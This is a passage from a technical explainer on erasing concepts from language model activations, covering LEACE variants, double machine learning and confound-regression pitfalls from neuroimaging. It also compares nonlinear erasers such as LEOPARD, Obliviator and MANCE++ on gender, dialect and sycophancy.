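The formula for ordinary LEACE has the same structure, but with a predicted label in place of the true one. It predicts the label from the activation by linear regression, then regresses the activation on that prediction and keeps the residual. EleutherAI also derived an intermediate version, free-form LEACE, which uses the best prediction of any kind, the probability of the concept given the activation. A prediction varies less than the true label, so the eraser has to subtract a larger multiple of it to cancel the same covariance, which makes the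 edit larger. The results for the example with mean difference (2, 2) are as follows.

| Eraser | What it regresses the activation on | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle LEACE | The true label | 2.0 |
| Free-form LEACE | The best guess from the activation | 3.2 |
| Ordinary LEACE | The best linear guess from the activation | 3.6 |

Oracle LEACE changes the activations less than the other edits do, but it requires concept labels. It is better suited to labelled datasets than to models in use, where those labels are rarely available.

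### How an edit can add information

Using the label can also make the edit reveal the concept more clearly. In the earlier example, the values are 1 or 7 with the concept and 1 or 3 without it. A 1 can come from either group, so if the groups are equally large, the best possible guess is right 75% of the time. Oracle LEACE subtracts 1 from the values with the concept and adds 1 to the others, which gives 0 or 6 with the concept and 2 or 4 without it. Both groups now average 3, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. But the groups no longer share any value, so a nonlinear classifier can be right every time.

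Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the concept to an activation, because it computes the edited activation x' from the original x alone, by a fixed rule. Anyone who has x can apply the rule themselves, so they can learn nothing about the label z from x' that they couldn't learn from x. This result is called the data processing inequality in information theory. Oracle LEACE computes x' from both x and z, so the inequality doesn't apply, and each edited activation can contain information about the label used to edit it.

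The inequality limits the total information but not how easily a particular classifier can extract it. A small neural network might do better after an edit that happens to make the remaining information easier to use. Even so, ordinary LEACE can't add information that was absent from the original activation.

Networks exploit these traces in practice. In preliminary experiments by EleutherAI, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited by oracle LEACE often became better at detecting the concept than networks trained on the original data. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, saw this "backfiring" in image classifiers with a label-dependent extension of LEACE that also equalises covariances. They attribute it to the limits on pixel values. If every pixel starts between 0 and 255, transforming each class differently gives each class its own range,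 which a sufficiently flexible network can recognise.

Confound regression in neuroimaging can fail in a similar way, called confound leakage. The risk is greatest when a new classifier trains on the edited data. EleutherAI suspects that oracle LEACE is most useful for a frozen model, which cannot learn to use the traces. The frozen model's response to them still needs to be tested, especially if its existing nonlinear steps are sensitive to them.

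### Replacing linear residuals with flexible ones

Linear regression removes only what a straight line can predict. Suppose z is a numerical concept, such as the intensity of a sentiment, that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and x = z². The best straight line for predicting x from z is flat, so the residual keeps all of x's variation and can be used to tell whether z is zero. A flexible model could learn the relationship and subtract z² from x.

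Double machine learning is the standard way to use flexible predictions of this kind in economics. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed it to estimate the effect of one variable on another when there are many controls. In the notation used above, they assume

y = θx + g(z) + u and x = m(z) + v

where θ is the effect of interest, g and m are unknown functions that may be complicated, and u and v are noise. One version of the procedure has four steps:

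1. Split the data into two halves. On one half, train machine learning models to predict x from z and y from z.
2. On the other half, subtract the predictions from x and y to get two sets of residuals.
3. Regress the residuals of y on the residuals of x. The slope is an estimate of θ.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

If the models in step 1 are linear regressions and we use the same data throughout, this procedure reduces to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Machine learning models add a difficulty because the simplification used to keep them from fitting noise also biases their predictions. A naive method trains a model for g(z), subtracts its prediction from y and leaves x unchanged, so the model's errors pass directly into the estimate of θ. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues using random forests, the naive estimate was badly biased, while the double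 version, which also adjusts x, was approximately unbiased on the same data.

Residualising x as well as y improves the estimate because the bias then depends on the product of the errors in the two predictions. If each error is about 0.1 in suitable units, their product is about 0.01, so two mediocre models can produce a good estimate. Residualising y is optional in the linear theorem, but here it helps to limit the bias.

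Splitting the data prevents a different problem: a flexible model partly fits the noise in its training examples, so its residuals on those examples are misleading. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an artificial example of a model whose errors shrink almost as fast as is statistically possible, but whose predictions include a little of each outcome's noise. Splitting removes the resulting bias, which would otherwise grow relative to the sampling error as the dataset gets larger.

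For a concept with only two values, flexible residuals of this kind add nothing. The best prediction of x from a two-valued label is the average of each group, and linear regression already gives those averages, so the residuals would still be ±3 and ±1. The same is true for a concept with several categories if each category has its own indicator variable. Flexible prediction helps only when the concept is a numerical scale or a combination of several variables whose effects interact.

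Even then, the residual need not be independent of the concept. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) describes the remaining variation as mean independent of the controls, which means that its average doesn't depend on their values, though its spread still can. Mean independence is enough for estimating θ, but not for erasure, because some classifiers can use any difference between the groups.

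Flexible prediction can also go from the activation to the label, as in free-form LEACE. This requires the probability of the concept given each possible activation, which is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network on a large dataset to estimate it, but demonstrates the method on a toy problem with a known formula. Even a perfect estimate would guarantee only zero covariance between the edited activations and the label.

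### What full independence would require

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim for independence directly. Their method resembles a nonlinear version of the regression residual. In regression, the residual and the label are together enough to reconstruct x, because x is the sum of the residual and the prediction from the label. They train an encoder network to turn each activation into an erased representation, and a decoder network to reconstruct the activation from that representation and the concept label.

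Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between the erased representation and the concept. The reconstruction term discourages the encoder from discarding unrelated information, but the encoder doesn't have to preserve the concept because the decoder receives the label separately. The encoder's only input is the activation, so by the data processing inequality its output can't contain more information about the label than the activation does.

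Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, no classifier can detect the concept in the erased representation, which keeps everything else. They don't prove that training will meet these conditions. Training uses a finite sample and can stop at an imperfect solution, so the usual checks with new classifiers and new data are still necessary.

Language models also present a practical obstacle, because their later layers expect a different format from that of the erased representation. The decoder can get around this by using the same concept value for every example. Its output then has the format of an activation and depends only on the erased representation. In the ideal case, that output is also independent of the concept, so the edit would make every text look as if it had the same concept value.

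The theorem also assumes that each activation comes from two independent sources, the concept and everything else. Simulations by Simai and colleagues suggest that small departures from this assumption do little harm. Larger ones make it impossible to remove the concept completely without losing other information. In the earlier example of the nurses, any edit that removes all the information about gender also removes some of the information about profession.

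## What went wrong when neuroscientists regressed out confounds?

Neuroscientists often use regression to remove unwanted variables from brain scans, and they have documented several ways this goes wrong. Regression can push a classifier's accuracy below chance, and it can add the information it was meant to remove. Most of these failures come from the mathematics rather than from anything specific to brains, so some also affect language model activations.

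### Decoding gender from brain scans

Brain decoding means training a classifier on brain scans to predict something about a person, such as a diagnosis or the kind of picture they are looking at. A scan records a measurement for each small cube of the brain, called a voxel, so it is a long list of numbers, like an activation. The classifier plays the same role as a probe.

When a decoder succeeds, we don't know which information it used. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, give the example of predicting gender from brain structure. Some brain areas are larger in women and others in men, but men also have about 15% more volume inside the skull on average. A researcher studying the local differences can't tell from the decoder's accuracy whether it relies on them or just on overall size. In scans of 217 people, brain size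 alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5.

Giving the decoder brain size as an extra input doesn't solve the problem. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the least-squares coefficients on the voxels would reflect only variation that brain size doesn't explain. But researchers judge a decoder by its accuracy, which would still include everything brain size contributes.

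Snoek and colleagues therefore compared three other methods, evaluating each with tenfold cross-validation. This procedure splits the data into ten parts, called folds, then trains the decoder on nine and tests it on the tenth. It repeats this until every fold has been used for testing.

Counterbalancing drops participants until the confound no longer correlates significantly with the target. This left 117 people for the grey matter analysis and 131 for the white matter analysis. In many of the tests, the decoder's performance rose, even though it had lost a useful clue and many of its training examples. The people who remained were easier to classify than those who had been dropped. In a simulated dataset that Snoek and colleagues selected to make this effect obvious, the classifier got 75% of the dropped examples wrong, compared with 20% of the others. Counterbalancing raised its accuracy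 from 59% to 80%, but the higher figure is weak evidence of its accuracy in the full population.

Regressing brain size out of every voxel, using all 217 people at once, instead pushed performance significantly below chance in every white-matter test and in some of the grey-matter ones. This is strange because a decoder with no information should be right about half the time.

The cause is that the regression uses the test data. Suppose a voxel contains only noise, there are 100 men and 100 women, and the confound matches gender perfectly. Regressing out the confound on the whole dataset makes the average for each gender exactly zero. If the 90 men in the training folds average +0.03, the 10 men in the test fold must average −0.27. Similarly, if the 90 women in the training folds average −0.03, the 10 in the test fold must average +0.27. The decoder learns that higher values indicate men,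 but in the test fold the women have the higher average.

The effect on each voxel is small, but the errors add up across voxels. In simulations with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound that matched the target perfectly, the decoder got every test example wrong. The bias was smaller when the confound and the target were less strongly correlated.

Fold-wise regression solves this by estimating the relationship between brain size and each voxel from the training folds alone, then using those estimates to correct both the training and the test data. The test averages no longer have to cancel out the training averages. With this method, the gender decoder performed better than chance but worse than it had without correction, as we would expect if it had relied partly on brain size. On simulated noise, decoding was at chance.

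Snoek and colleagues suspect that the downward bias has affected published results. In 2013, Todd and colleagues regressed out reaction times using the whole dataset and found that they could no longer decode which rule people were following. A later study controlled for reaction times differently and could still decode the rules in many brain areas.

### How regression can add a confound

Fold-wise regression doesn't prevent confound leakage, in which the regression itself adds information about the confound to the features. Suppose a yes/no feature, recorded as 1 or 0, is present in 40% of class A and 60% of class B. The best guess from this feature is right 60% of the time if the classes are equally large. Now let the confound be the class itself. Regression subtracts 0.4 from the feature for everyone in class A and 0.6 for everyone in class B, which produces the following values:

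- Class A has residuals of −0.4 and 0.6.
- Class B has residuals of −0.6 and 0.4.

As in the oracle LEACE example, the two classes now have the same average but share no values, so a linear classifier learns nothing and a nonlinear one can classify every example correctly. Fitting the regression on separate training data doesn't help, because the regression still subtracts a different number from each class, using the class label of every test example.

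A slight difference between the classes is enough for this to happen. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (*Confound-leakage*, 2022) simulated a yes/no feature that was equally common in both classes, and regression leaked nothing. When they swapped two values in each fold, making the classes very slightly different, the AUROC after regression rose to a perfect 1.0.

They also found leakage in real data. In one dataset, the task was to predict which of a bank's customers would open a fixed-term deposit. They used a small decision tree, which classifies customers by checking whether features are above or below certain values. For the strongest possible confound, they used the answer itself and regressed it out of the features. The features hardly changed (their median correlation with the originals was 0.99), but the tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98.

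An increase like this doesn't prove leakage, because removing a confound can also make a real pattern easier to see. Hamdan and colleagues used two checks to distinguish these explanations:

1. Shuffle each feature among the examples, then apply the regression and train a classifier. Shuffling destroys any relationship between the features and the target, so whatever the classifier can still predict must come from the regression.
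2. Train a classifier on only the part that the regression subtracts. If regression had merely cleared away noise, this part should predict the target less well than the original features do.

Both checks indicated leakage in the bank data. The shuffled features gave an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, without confound regression and 0.98 with it. The table also shows results for a medical dataset and a simulation. The simulation uses R², the share of variation in a numerical target that the model predicts. An R² of zero is no better than always predicting the average.

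| Data and measure | Original features | After regression | Shuffled, then regressed | Subtracted part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers (AUROC) | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| ADHD, with depression as the confound (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Simulation (R²) | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.51 |

The medical dataset contained 6,016 speech measurements from each of 126 people, and the task was to tell those with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from those without it. Many people with ADHD also have depression, and a useful test should not mistake one for the other. When Hamdan and colleagues regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Regressing out the depression score alone raised it to 0.91. The AUROC was still 0.84 with shuffled features, so much of the performance of a classifier that looked good enough for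 clinical use could have come from information about depression that the regression had added to the features.

The simulation shows that shuffling can miss a leak. Hamdan and colleagues simulated a feature and a target related only through the confound, so any improvement after regression had to be leakage. The shuffled feature did not predict the target, but the subtracted part revealed the leak. The researchers know of no procedure that can rule out leakage completely, and recommend treating any improvement after confound regression with suspicion.

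Using the target as its own confound is an extreme test, and weaker confounds leaked less. Hamdan and colleagues created confounds whose correlations with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and found signs of leakage in five of ten benchmark datasets. Leakage also depended on the type of classifier. In the extreme test, performance rose in eight of the ten datasets for decision trees and in seven for a neural network with one hidden layer, a common choice for a nonlinear probe.

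### Later steps can undo earlier ones

Functional MRI records a time series for each voxel by measuring a signal related to blood oxygen, typically every few seconds. Head movement, breathing and heartbeat also affect the signal, and researchers usually remove their effects in several separate steps. *Sliding windows analysis can undo the effects of preprocessing* (2024) describes earlier work by the same group showing that a later step can bring back variation that a previous one removed.

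Regressing out confounds one at a time can bring back a correlation that an earlier step removed. Suppose a voxel's signal at four moments is (4, 0, −2, −2) and head movement is (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives a correlation of 0.82. Regressing the signal on movement leaves (2, −2, 0, 0), which is uncorrelated with movement. Regressing this on a slow drift in the scanner, (1, 0, 0, −1), then leaves (1, −2, 0, 1), which has a correlation of −0.41 with movement. The drift is itself correlated with movement, so subtracting some of it changes the signal's correlation with movement. Regressing the original signal on movement and drift together leaves (1, −1, −1, 1), which is uncorrelated with both.

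Analyzing shorter time spans can have a similar effect. A sliding-window analysis measures how strongly brain areas are correlated within short stretches of a scan. Even if the cleaned signal is uncorrelated with movement over the whole scan, the two can be correlated within a single stretch. This resembles the biographies in which gender was undetectable overall but detectable within professions.

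Neuroscientists haven't settled on a standard order for the steps. A 2026 review of brain scanning before surgery, *Resting-State vs. Task-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Neurosurgical Planning*, warns that different choices can produce different maps of brain networks from the same raw data.

### Negative correlations that regression creates

Some disturbances, such as changes in breathing, affect the signal across the whole brain. To remove them, many researchers average the signal over all voxels and regress this average out of each voxel, a procedure called global signal regression. A well-known 2005 study used it on people at rest and reported that the brain has two large networks, one of which becomes more active as the other becomes less active.

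In 2009, Murphy, Birn and colleagues, in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations*, proved that the procedure creates negative relationships whatever the brain is doing. The proof assumes that each voxel's series has mean zero:

1. The global signal is the average of the voxels, so when we regress the voxels on it, the slopes average exactly 1.
2. Subtracting the predictions therefore removes the whole average, and the residuals of all the voxels add up to zero at every moment.
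3. Choose any voxel, called the seed. Its covariance with the sum of all the residuals is zero, because that sum is always zero.
4. Part of this total is the seed's covariance with itself, which is its variance and therefore positive. Its covariances with the other voxels must add up to a negative number of the same size.

Even if all the voxels had been positively correlated before the regression, some would have negative covariance with the seed afterwards. With only two voxels, the correlation after regression is always −1. The proof also extends step 4 from covariances to correlations, but this is only approximate because voxels differ in variance. Murphy and Fox (2017), in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression*, state more carefully that the slopes from regressing each voxel on the seed average exactly zero, while the correlations are only roughly centred on zero.

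Murphy and colleagues then scanned twelve people at rest and correlated each voxel's signal with that of a seed in one of the two networks. Before global signal regression, at most 0.59% of any person's voxels had a significant negative correlation with the seed. Afterwards, an average of 5.11% did.

In another experiment, eight people watched a flashing checkerboard and held their breath at various times. Breath-holding raises the signal throughout the brain, while the checkerboard mainly affects the visual areas. After global signal regression, the areas with negative correlations changed depending on when people held their breath. If the regression had removed only the effect of breathing, the maps of correlated areas would have matched those from when people only watched the checkerboard.

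The proof doesn't show that the opposed networks are an artefact. Fox also published a paper in 2009, which confirmed the proof but defended the method. In a joint 2017 paper, the former opponents Murphy and Fox agreed that the mathematics forces some values to be negative but doesn't determine where in the brain they appear, or whether they appear in the same places in different people. Some studies have also found opposed networks without using global signal regression. Murphy and Fox concluded that the procedure can be useful, for example to reduce the effects of movement and breathing, but that it also removes real brain activity contained in the global signal.

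### Looking at what the regression removed

Bright and Murphy (2015), in *Is fMRI “noise” really noise?*, examined the part of the signal that regression removes, which researchers usually discard to study the residuals. They scanned twelve people at rest, regressed out 24 variables that described head movement, and searched the removed part for groups of voxels whose signals changed together.

Neuroscientists examined the part of the data that regression had discarded and found the same networks they normally look for in the cleaned data. For nine networks, the correlation between the maps from the discarded and cleaned data ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. Researchers typically treat values above 0.25 as significant.

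In a control experiment, Bright and Murphy replaced the movement variables with artificial ones that changed at similar speeds but were unrelated to the real movements. The part of the signal these variables removed also contained the networks, as did a random 10% of the images in each scan. These results suggest that the networks account for so much of the signal that almost any sample of it contains them. Finding them in the part removed by the real movement variables therefore doesn't show that head movement is closely tied to brain activity.

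The number of variables matters as well as their content. Each scan had 160 usable images, so 24 arbitrary variables would explain about 15% (24/160) of the variation in pure noise. They would remove a similar share of any real signal that had no pattern over time. According to Discover's *Is There Signal in the fMRI Noise?*, Bright and Murphy expect this to be less of a problem in longer scans, where the same number of variables takes up a smaller share of the data.

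### A lie detector that also detected selfishness

Deception is especially difficult to decode because people often lie for their own benefit. A decoder trained on lies and truths might instead detect selfishness, or the discomfort of breaking a social norm. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* with two games that differed only in the messages players could send.

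In both games, the participant saw two ways of dividing money with another player, such as $10 for one and $7 for the other, or the reverse. The other player chose between them without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, the participant sent a message claiming that one option would earn the other player more. In the control game, the message only stated which option the participant preferred. Participants could be equally selfish in both games, but could lie only in the deception game.

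The researchers trained a linear decoder on brain scans from the deception game. Given one average image of a new participant lying and one of the same participant telling the truth, it identified which was which 78.8% of the time. In the control game, where nobody was lying, the same decoder distinguished selfish from generous choices 69.7% of the time, which was not significantly worse. It did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from honest but selfish choices.

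Lee and colleagues tried several ways to remove the shared signal. Regressing behaviour in the control game out of behaviour in the deception game reduced the confound, but it also made the decoder worse at detecting lies. Deleting the most confounded voxels and relabelling the control choices as truthful also weakened lie detection.

Their most successful method was a projection, although they applied it to the decoder and not to the scans. Let b be the decoder's weights, and let c list the covariance of each voxel with selfish choices in the control game. The new weights are

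b' = b − [(b·c)/(c·c)] c

This is the formula for orthogonal projection, where the deleted direction is c scaled to length one. For a fixed decoder, changing the weights this way is equivalent to keeping the old weights and projecting c out of every brain image, because b'·x equals b·x' for every image x, where x' is the projected image. The decoder's output then has zero covariance with selfishness in the data used to compute c.

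The projection reduced the decoder's correlation with selfish choices in the control game to −0.007. On individual decisions in the deception game, the decoder's AUROC for detecting lies fell only from 0.566 to 0.560. It could also now distinguish lies from honest but selfish choices with an AUROC of 0.533, while no other method did better than chance. This is evidence that the scans contain some signal specific to deception, but the signal is far too weak to detect individual lies. The projection also corrects only for processes that occur in both games. If inventing a false message takes more effort than stating a preference, for instance, the decoder could still be detecting that effort.

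### Which failures carry over to activations

Ordinary projection can't cause the kind of confound leakage found in the ADHD study, because it doesn't use the label of the example it edits. Oracle LEACE uses that label, so it can cause this leakage. Computers also store activations as rounded numbers, and rounding made leakage worse in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, where a random feature predicted a random target well after regression only if they had rounded the feature first.

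The below-chance bias carries over to concept projection. If we fit a projection on a whole dataset and then cross-validate a new probe on the same data, any small difference in means in the training folds reverses in the test fold, as it did with the brain scans. This could hide concept information that remains after the projection, making the erasure look better than it is. Refitting the projection on each set of training folds avoids this.

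Like linear projection, fold-wise regression can leave nonlinear information behind. Snoek and colleagues suggest removing it with nonlinear regression, but this can't help when the confound has only two values, as in the example with residuals of ±3 and ±1.

Order also matters when we project out concept directions one at a time, because the concept removed second can remain detectable. In the brain scans, the variable removed first came back. Suppose the difference in means is (1, 0) for the first concept and (0.6, 0.8) for the second. Projecting out (1, 0) changes the second concept's difference in means to (0, 0.8). If we then project out its original direction, (0.6, 0.8), a difference of (−0.384, 0.288) remains, which is 48% as long as the original, and a linear probe can still detect the concept. The first concept stays erased because its difference in means is already zero, and a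 linear map keeps it at zero. To erase both concepts, we can recompute the second difference in means after the first projection, or project out both directions in a single step.

The artefact from global signal regression can appear when we compare concept directions. If we subtract the average of several concept vectors from each of them, the resulting vectors add up to zero. Two such vectors always point in opposite directions, and three of equal length have an average cosine of −0.5. A negative cosine after this subtraction is therefore no evidence that the model represents the concepts as opposites.

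Shared variation is harder to avoid. If lying and selfishness change a language model's activations in similar ways, the difference in means between lies and truths will contain some of both, and projecting it out will remove some of both. Other directions that researchers identify with deception could have the same problem. Accidental loss matters less than in short brain scans, because a single random direction accounts for only 1/2,880 of the variation in an activation of 2,880 numbers, on average. But deleting 300 random directions would remove about 10%. We can also examine the discarded part, as Bright and Murphy did. When we delete one direction, that part is a single number per activation, x·v, so we can easily test which other concepts it predicts.

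## Can a nonlinear classifier still recover the concept?

Nonlinear classifiers can often recover a concept almost as well after linear projection as before it. Linear guardedness makes the average activations of the concept's groups equal, but their distributions can still differ in spread and shape. Newer erasure methods hide much more of the concept from researchers' test probes. Most of them also cause more collateral damage than LEACE, and none guarantees protection against every classifier on real language model activations.

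### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose one number in the activation follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 when the concept is present and 1 when it is absent. A linear classifier learns nothing from this number, but values far from zero are more common with the concept. If we guess that the concept is present whenever the absolute value exceeds 1.57, we are right for 60% of the examples with the concept and 88% of those without it, or about 74% overall if the two groups are the same size.

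Much smaller differences can add up. If the standard deviations are 1.1 and 1, the best rule for a single number is right only 52% of the time. But if 100 independent numbers differ in this way, a rule based on the sum of their squares is right about 75% of the time. Activations have thousands of numbers, although correlated numbers add less information than independent ones.

LEACE leaves a lot of this information behind in practice. In the biography experiment described earlier, linear classifiers could not detect gender in BERT's vectors after LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tested such vectors with a small neural network, which identified gender with 99.4% accuracy before LEACE and 98.6% after. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

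### Protection against one kind of classifier

By 2019, Gonen and Goldberg had shown that word embeddings retain gender information after linear debiasing. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove nonlinearly encoded information with kernels. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors, and it equals the dot product of two longer lists of features computed from them. For a vector of two numbers, one common kernel corresponds to six features: a constant, the two numbers, their squares and their product. A linear rule on these features is a quadratic rule on the original vector, so a linear projection of the features can remove quadratic information.

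Their method has three steps:

1. Compute 1,024 features for each word vector that approximate the chosen kernel.
2. Train a linear classifier and a projection of the features against each other, as in RLACE, to find the direction whose removal hurts the classifier most.
3. Train a neural network to turn each original word vector into a new one whose features match the projected features. This step is needed because the projection edits the features, while later uses need an ordinary word vector.

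Before the edit, classifiers using any of the kernels identified a word's gender with over 99% accuracy. After it, a polynomial classifier averaged 59% if it used the same kernel that the edit had targeted, but 98% with different kernel settings. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the edit had targeted.

The edit did little damage, as the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity was 0.400 before it and at least 0.387 afterwards. This result is less impressive given how much gender information survived.

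Ravfogel and colleagues hoped to find one kernel whose features contained all the gender information, but they did not. Their explanation is that each kernel, and each setting of a kernel, defines a different set of features, so removing the concept from one set does not necessarily remove it from another.

### Why a failed probe proves little

The kernel experiment also shows that a weak probe can mislead. A classifier with a sigmoid kernel was right 49% of the time on most of the edited word vectors, while the neural network was right 97% of the time. Someone who had tested only the sigmoid classifier would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

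It helps to define information relative to a class of probes. The usable information for a class is how much its best probe reduces the loss compared with the best constant guess. Linear guardedness means that the usable information for linear probes is zero. The same activations can still contain plenty of usable information for quadratic probes, which also use squares and products of the activation coordinates.

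Quirke and Belrose extend the LEACE theorem to polynomial probes. They prove that, for the usual training losses, no polynomial of degree N beats a constant guess if and only if the average of every product of up to N of the activation's numbers is the same in each class. Degree 1 requires equal means, and degree 2 also requires equal covariances. For an activation of 2,880 numbers, an edit would have to equalise 2,880 means for degree 1, about 4.1 million more variances and covariances for degree 2, and about 4 billion more averages of three-way products for degree 3. Even then, it could leave information that a degree-4 probe could use.

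If a probe can predict the concept on new examples, the activations still contain information about it. If it fails, the information may be gone, or the probe may be the wrong type, have too little training data or stop training too soon. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by fixing the probe's size and training before comparing erasure methods, and by trying several types of probe.

We can also measure how hard the concept is to learn from the activations. Suppose we want to send the concept labels to someone who already has the activations. We train a probe on the first batch of labels, use its predictions to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. The total number of bits sent is called the description length, and it is low if the probe learns quickly.

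For gender in the biographies, LEACE raised the description length nearly sixfold, from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits. This means gender became harder to learn, though a probe with enough data still identified it almost perfectly. The added difficulty might matter for a model that learns from little data, but it doesn't stop someone with many labelled examples from recovering gender.

Description length becomes hard to interpret when it is very high. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured it on 100,000 biographies, whose gender labels take 100 kilobits to send without a probe. Several erasers in their comparison scored between 190 and 240 kilobits, so the probes must have made confident mistakes. In that range, a higher score may reflect how badly the probe overfitted more than how much gender information is left.

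### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger developed LEOPARD, which tries to make the whole distribution of activations the same with and without the concept. It is still an orthogonal projection, but it usually deletes many directions, and the user chooses how many to keep. To measure the gap between the groups, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(a, a') + average k(b, b') − 2 × average k(a, b)

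Here a and a' are activations with the concept, b and b' are activations without it, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two activations get further apart. If both groups have the same distribution, pairs within a group are on average as similar as pairs from different groups, so the MMD is zero. With the Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

The earlier residuals were ±3 with the concept and ±1 without it, so the two groups have equal means. But with k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), the three averages in the formula are 0.50, 0.57 and 0.07, so MMD² is 0.93.

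LEOPARD adjusts the projection by gradient descent to shrink the MMD. It works better after an orthogonal version of LEACE has removed the difference in means. When LEOPARD kept 150 dimensions of the biography vectors, a nonlinear probe identified gender 82.1% of the time without this step and 55.9% of the time with it. The table shows results for the two-step version. The last column measures how well the vectors still predict profession or sentiment, or match human judgements of word similarity.

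| Data and concept | Edit | Dimensions kept | Nonlinear probe's accuracy | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | None | 768 | 99.4% | Profession: 80.0% |
| Biographies, gender | LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | Profession: 79.8% |
| Biographies, gender | LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | Profession: 65.5% |
| Biographies, gender | LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | Profession: 54.1% |
| Tweets, dialect | None | 300 | 88.0% | Sentiment: 75.8% |
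| Tweets, dialect | LEACE | 299 | 84.5% | Sentiment: 75.7% |
| Tweets, dialect | LEOPARD | 15 | 57.2% | Sentiment: 70.2% |
| Word vectors, gender | None | 300 | 100% | Similarity: 0.70 |
| Word vectors, gender | LEACE | 298 | 96.3% | Similarity: 0.69 |
| Word vectors, gender | LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8% | Similarity: 0.64 |

A linear projection can bring the accuracy of these nonlinear probes close to chance, but only by deleting most of the space. For the biographies, this meant deleting 618 of 768 dimensions, which lowered accuracy on profession by over 14 percentage points. Some of that loss is unavoidable because gender and profession are related.

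The tweet dataset is a cleaner test because it is balanced for both dialect and sentiment. KRaM, an eraser that uses a neural network instead of a projection, did better on both measures with this dataset. After KRaM, a probe identified dialect 53.7% of the time, and sentiment accuracy was 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that orthogonal projection is limited when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly.

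### Erasing what a nonlinear probe finds

Other methods edit each activation differently, depending on where it lies. Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) trains a nonlinear probe and moves every activation to the probe's decision boundary, where the probe scores the classes equally. It then trains a new probe on the edited activations and repeats.

Obliviator alternates between two steps. It trains a neural network, the encoder, to transform the activations so that they depend less on the concept but keep other information. It then computes kernel features of the result and projects out the directions that best predict the concept. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), the encoder may lose useful features if it is trained too little, while too much training before the erasure starts can produce representations too complex for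 the smooth functions that the method uses to detect dependence on the concept. The output can also have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, which prevents it from being put directly back into the language model.

*MANCE* starts from the idea that activations from natural text occupy a small, curved region of activation space. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it estimates that this region has only 34 to 53 dimensions locally. An edit that leaves the region may damage other concepts, so the method tries to stay close to natural activations. Its best version, MANCE++, works as follows:

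1. Apply LEACE to equalise the means.
2. Delete the two directions along which the variances of the two groups differ most.
3. Train a nonlinear probe and find, for each activation, the direction that changes the probe's output fastest.
4. Find the nearest unedited activations. Keep only the part of the direction along which these neighbours vary, giving more weight to the directions in which they vary most.
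5. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 60 rounds, training a new probe every eight rounds.

The evaluation covers 119 settings. Of these, 39 pair each of 13 language models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) with each of three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. Each concept has a control that the edit should leave unchanged, such as profession for gender. Leakage is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. In the table, each method is allowed to lower accuracy on the control by up to 3 percentage points.

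| Method | Average leakage (percentage points) | Reduced to guessing, out of settings within the damage limit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| LEACE plus step 2 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

Another table in *MANCE* lists Obliviator as within the damage limit in only 13 settings, with no leakage in any of them. Both tables show it fully succeeding in 13 settings.

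The type of information left after LEACE depends on the concept. For sycophancy, the probe's accuracy after LEACE averaged 69.3%, compared with 56.0% for guessing. Deleting the two variance directions reduced the average to 56.3%. In Mistral-7B, deleting them reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 55.1%, which is exactly the guessing rate for that model. The remaining sycophancy information therefore seems to have been mostly a difference in variance. For gender, deleting the variance directions only reduced accuracy from 74.3% to 68.7%, well above the 53.9% for guessing.

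MANCE++ reduced accuracy on gender to chance in most models, but it did somewhat more damage than LEACE. With a limit of 5 points, it lowered accuracy on profession by an average of 1.4 points, while LEACE raised it by 0.2. When the concept was safety, neither method reduced accuracy on the control.

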